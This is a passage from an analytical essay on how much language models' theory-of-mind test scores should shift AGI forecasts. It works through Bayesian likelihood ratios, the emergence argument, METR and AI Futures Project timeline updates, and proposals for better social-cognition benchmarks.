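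Transfer is most likely between the tasks that Sahin and colleagues found to share components, which were about outdated beliefs, old photographs and copied lists in a computer program. Training on one of these might well improve the others. Testing this would be a good experiment because the programming questions involve no people. But the improvement would be in keeping track of old and new versions of a fact, and there is less reason to expect it to extend to planning or long-term memory.

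If gains from mental-state training do not carry over to other abilities, the indicator argument will depend on developers not training for the tests. Mental-state scores could follow general ability closely for years and then stop doing so once a company decided to train for them, perhaps because it wanted its assistant to be better with people. The resulting rise in scores might reflect a genuine improvement in mental-state ability, but it would no longer indicate progress in anything else.

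## How much should a mental-state result change a forecast of AGI?

Nearly any real rise in mental-state ability is some evidence that AGI is nearer, because the company that made the model better with people might have failed to do so. The strength of that evidence depends on how surprising the result would be if AGI were still a long way off.

### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by some date, which is odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A new model then gets a high score on a public mental-state test. The forecaster thinks the best models would score that high with probability 0.95 if AGI is coming by that date, and 0.80 if it isn't. These numbers are illustrative, but there is good reason to set the second one high, since GPT-4 did well on several such tests in 2023 despite obvious gaps elsewhere.

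likelihood ratio = .95 / .80 ≈ 1.19

odds after the result ≈ 0.43 × 1.19 ≈ 0.51

Odds of 0.51 correspond to a probability of about 34%, so the high score raises the forecast by four percentage points. On a harder test, where the two probabilities are .80 and .20, the likelihood ratio is 4 and a pass raises the forecast from 30% to about 63%.

| Test | Chance of a pass if AGI is near | Chance of a pass if it isn't | Forecast after a pass | Forecast after a failure |
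|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Harder test | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |

A failure has the same effect in both rows, because .05 / .20 and .20 / .80 both equal one quarter. Failing an easy test can therefore be very informative even if passing it would tell a forecaster almost nothing. On these numbers, a forecaster in late 2025 should have given more weight to GPT-5.1's 62% on the See-Know task than to its 96% on hidden feelings, provided the See-Know questions were sound.

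Most of the disagreement is about the .80, the chance that a model far from AGI would get a high score. Someone who put that chance at only 40% would move from 30% to about 50% on the same evidence. That might have been a reasonable estimate in early 2023, when hardly any system had passed, but it is much harder to defend now that so many have.

A forecaster also shouldn't count the same result twice. Anyone who arrived at 30% in late 2026, knowing the past three years' scores, has already made this update, so one more model passing the same tests provides almost no new evidence.

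### What the other scores already tell us

The calculation treats the mental-state score as if it were all we knew about the model. Usually we also know how well it does at mathematics, programming and general knowledge, how large it is and when it came out. Call all of this K. The ratio that matters is then:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the score if AGI is near, given K) / (probability of the score if it isn't, given K)

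If a model is already excellent at most other things, it will likely score high on a public false-belief test whether or not AGI arrives as forecast. If the probability of a high score is .97 when AGI arrives as forecast and .95 when it doesn't, the result raises a 30% forecast to 30.4%.

Passing a second, similar test may add little evidence. If a model passes two tests that each have a likelihood ratio of 4, and the results are independent once we know whether AGI is near, a 30% forecast rises to 87%. If every model that passes the first test also passes the second, the second result adds nothing and the forecast rises only to 63%. Language models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others, so the right forecast is usually closer to 63%.

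A mental-state score should change a forecast more when it is out of line with the model's other abilities. If a model could do research-level mathematics but consistently lost track of who knew what, we would learn that a large gap remained despite progress elsewhere. A weak model that was unusually good at understanding people would be evidence mainly about how separate that ability is from the others.

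### Emergence as a forecasting argument

The emergence argument is supposed to avoid this problem because it is about the training method rather than any one model. If theory of mind appeared without anyone training for it, the missing parts of AGI might too. To use this argument in a forecast, we need to know whether theory of mind really appeared without targeted training, whether anyone predicted it, and whether other abilities followed.

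It is plausible that language models acquired theory of mind without being trained for it specifically, but this is hard to check for the closed models that did best, because outsiders know least about their training. The training of the open models in Trott and colleagues' study is easier to check, but only 14 of the 41 were reliably sensitive to whether a character had seen the object move. The evidence least likely to reflect targeted training therefore shows a fairly modest ability.

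Kosinski describes emergent abilities as ones that their creators neither engineered nor anticipated. When he wrote, Science Robotics still listed giving machines theory of mind among the grand challenges. His assistant wrote the stories before the release of the models that solved them, which is better than choosing a test after seeing the results. But writing a test in advance is not the same as predicting when a model will pass it or what it will score.

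If nobody predicted an ability, its arrival is evidence that people are bad at predicting abilities. That is a reason to widen the range of dates in a forecast, but it is a reason to move the dates earlier only if the surprises keep going in the same direction. Kosinski's other examples do go in one direction. Besides translation and arithmetic, they include image models that learned to count and became subject to human-like optical illusions. But these are all successes, and to estimate how often an untrained ability turns up, we would also need to count the abilities that people hoped for and didn't get.

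Other abilities clearly did improve afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for a newer model was already about 12 hours.

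Someone who had concluded in 2023 that many more abilities were on the way would have been right, but their reasoning looks weaker now because the method changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that work. Developers can check those answers automatically, and they trained for those abilities on purpose. These gains support the view that current AI companies can build very capable systems, but they aren't an example of abilities appearing without developers training for them.

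It also gives a reason to expect social ability to lag, since it is hard to check automatically whether a model has handled a colleague well. That prediction may be wrong, but it is more useful than "other abilities will emerge" because we could see it fail.

### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Kosinski describes false-belief tasks as a gold standard for testing theory of mind in people. After language models passed them, critics said the tasks were in the training data, too easy, or valid only for children. A reader might reasonably suspect that these critics would have discounted any test a machine passed.

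One reply is that a pass can show that the test was poor. Until recently, nobody had given a false-belief story to a fluent system that wasn't a person. When such a system passes but still has large gaps in other abilities, we learn that a pass is compatible with those gaps. In the worked update, this finding raises the .40 to .80 and lowers the value of a pass from twenty points to four. A critic who makes that change for this reason isn't necessarily being evasive.

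I find this reply convincing for false-belief tasks, partly because the main objections to them are older than the models. Bloom and German argued in 2000 that the task was a poor test of children's theory of mind, so they could not have made the argument to discount GPT-4's results.

Critics can consistently give failures more weight than passes, as the public test in the table shows, but they can't treat a failure as strong evidence and a pass as none. If a pass is equally likely whether or not AGI is near, so is a failure, and neither should change the forecast. A critic who cites failures as evidence therefore has to give passes some weight, even if only a little.

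Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It rates a definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether it yields a test that a system could fail;
- whether it requires breadth across different domains, fixed in advance;
- whether it specifies if the system must set its own goals;
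- whether it specifies whom or what the system has to match;
- whether the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time.

The procedure doesn't combine these into a total. It adds a separate audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it, and who may change it.

The fifth criterion applies to moving goalposts. It lets people revise a threshold if they record the change, keep earlier results interpretable, and apply the new rule only to future results. A threshold that anyone, including an enthusiast, can alter after the results are in fails the criterion. Aguilera Briones points out that if AGI just means beating people at many tasks, the person making the claim can choose the tasks after seeing what the system is good at.

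Kosinski revised his tasks after testing models on them, and the revisions lowered those models' scores. He logged the changes and published both sets of tasks, so anyone can compare them. Strictly speaking, he applied a new rule to known results, but I think the criterion is too strict here, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a test should fix it and retest every model. Changing the standard is suspicious when the researcher doesn't retest the models or doesn't admit that the old result would have counted.

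Aguilera Briones applies the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Based on sources from 2024 and 2025, the claim holds under the definition based on task performance but not under three others. It is undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence about jobs, and has no yes-or-no answer under a sceptical position. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise demonstrates the procedure, but its results haven't been validated.

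A forecaster has to decide which milestone to forecast before updating on any evidence. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date is 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those surveys predate much of the recent progress, but the 69-year gap between two fairly similar milestones is far larger than any change a mental-state score could make to a forecast.

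### What forecasters were using in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes unusually detailed forecasts. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used three methods to estimate when AI would automate coding, based on METR's time horizons, the revenue of AI companies, and "uplift", meaning how much faster software engineers at those companies work with AI. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

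By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had changed their forecasts substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Beating experts this broadly is at least as demanding a standard as most definitions of AGI.

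The biggest reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. If the chance was 40% under a rival hypothesis, seeing the speed-up would have raised the odds of that hypothesis against the model at least tenfold. Another high score on a false-belief test would have surprised very few people that much.

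The report has weaknesses as evidence. METR's range for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that these would change the broad conclusions. Several of their methods give similar dates, but this agreement adds less support than it seems to, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures.

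The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's findings moved many others toward shorter timelines too.

None of the forecasting methods in the November update involves social cognition. They extrapolate skill at choosing research directions, self-reported productivity gains, the share of research that Anthropic has automated, and AI's effect on software research. One is a simple model of how fast progress would go once AI improves itself.

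This omission is reasonable in a forecast of automated AI research, because a system could speed up research enormously even with poor social skills. It matters more in the forecast about virtually all tasks, which include managing, negotiating and caring for people. The unstated assumption is presumably that superhuman AI researchers would soon supply whatever is still missing. Models' current results on social tasks hardly matter to a forecaster who accepts that assumption, but they should carry more weight for one who doubts it, perhaps because social skill takes slow practice with real people.

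Judgement is the closest thing to social ability that the recent evidence covers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and included tasks without clear right answers. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation that colleagues will find useful takes some idea of what they need, but it also takes scientific judgement, and this result doesn't distinguish between them.

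### Google DeepMind's requirements and its contest

Google DeepMind's protocol for measuring progress toward AGI sets out what a good cognitive test needs. Each task should isolate a particular ability. The test items should be private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Tasks should range from easy to very hard for people and come in several formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. Every score should come with an estimate of its uncertainty, including how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same task.

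Most of the mental-state tests that language models have passed do not meet this standard. Google DeepMind itself says that many good benchmarks are fully public.

To get better tests, Google ran a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Social cognition was one of five tracks. Google offered $10,000 for each of the two best entries per track and four grand prizes of $25,000, and planned to announce the results on 1 June. Because the prizes are for benchmark design, a forecaster can't use them to judge how good models are with people.

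zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, which won a prize in the executive functions track. In one game, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building. The models that could describe what a partner knew and then ignored it failed in much the same way.

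zxsimon also doubts that benchmark scores carry over to real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking tests of people to success in their jobs, and there is little of the kind for language models. A good benchmark should therefore either closely resemble the real task or give stable results when the prompt and setting change. zxsimon concedes that Turn Bench does neither.

### Tests that would move a forecast

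Six kinds of evidence would be much more useful than another public score. The table shows what I think each argument implies for the first five. The sixth, registering predictions in advance, applies to all of them.

| Evidence | Component argument | Indicator argument | Emergence argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Scores hold up on questions no developer has seen | Private social scores follow private scores in other fields | Scores hold up in models known not to have trained on such tests |
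| Representative human baseline | Models pass the median adult on social cognition as a whole | Models that outrank more people socially also outrank more people elsewhere | Models climb the human ranking without social training |
| Matched controls | Models get both versions of each story right | Gains on the stories go with gains on unrelated tasks | Success on both versions appears before anyone trains on such pairs |
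| Unfamiliar interaction | Models adapt to new people and use what they infer | Models that adapt best to people also learn other new tasks fastest | Skill with people appears without interactive training |
| Causal evidence from inside | No prediction, unless AGI must work as people do | Damage to belief tracking also harms abilities unrelated to people | Belief tracking forms while the model is learning to predict text |

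Private test questions are easier to arrange for open models than for closed ones, because testing a closed model normally requires sending the questions to the company. In August 2026 Google DeepMind began to address this with a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmarks of proprietary models more trustworthy (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). If such a system kept the questions from the developer, a sharp drop from public to private scores would be strong evidence of contamination. Similar scores on both would rule out only contamination, so on their own they would not change a forecast of AGI much.

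A representative baseline would give "human level" a fixed meaning. Baselines so far have included paid online workers, graduate students, the majority vote of a crowd, and the agreement of two annotators. Google DeepMind wants its representative sample of adults to get the same instructions, response format and tools as the models. A model might well be above the median on short stories and below it on reading the people in a tense meeting, and the component argument depends on both abilities.

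Matched controls should be scored by the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right. A separate control without minds, like the photograph of the food truck, would show how much of a gain is specific to beliefs. Each item should also be repeated many times. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes a benchmark of 544 prompts, launched in November, that tests whether models get simple questions right every time. Reliability matters a lot when dealing with people, since a model that is right about someone's knowledge 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of being right twenty times in a row.

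I expect the largest updates to come from tests of unfamiliar interactions. ARC Prize's games are a possible template because the player has to work out the rules. They also show that an unfamiliar test can fail to isolate an ability. The first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 went to a small open model that wrote and ran Python code, treating each game as an interactive coding problem. That approach is legitimate in the games, but in a social test it might mean fitting a program to a partner's habits without considering what the partner knows.

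A better test would have a model work for several weeks with strangers, some of whom were mistaken, secretive or changed their minds. The model's success should depend on noticing this. Testers could also have the model bet on what each person will do, an idea from zxsimon, with payoffs that reveal how confident it is. The bets would help testers tell whether the model is ignorant or just cautious, which was hard to do with GPT-4 and the faux pas stories. If a model far from AGI would rarely do well on such a test, a success could have a likelihood ratio near the 4 in the worked update.

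Evidence from inside models would bear most on the emergence argument. Researchers could take an open model with published training data and intermediate versions, and look for when it starts to infer what a character knows from what that character saw. If this happened before any training on social tasks, and altering the mechanism behind the inference changed how the model treated a partner, it would be hard to deny that the ability had appeared without being specifically trained. We still wouldn't know whether other abilities would follow.

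Registering a prediction takes little effort, and forecasters already do it for other abilities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the forecasters checked their scenario's numbers against events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Cotra published a numerical forecast of time horizons in January, so it was possible to see within two months that it looked too low.

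Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, shows how to score such predictions. Entrants submitted code that predicted whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, and the organisers ran it on unreleased answers. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. A 90% prediction scores .01 if it comes true and .81 if it doesn't, while a 50% prediction always scores .25.

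The same method could test the indicator argument directly. One forecaster would predict how new models will do on unrelated tasks, such as planning or long-term memory, from their size, release date and scores in mathematics and programming. A second would use the same information plus the models' mental-state scores. If the second didn't get a lower Brier score over a large number of models, the mental-state scores would not have improved the forecasts.
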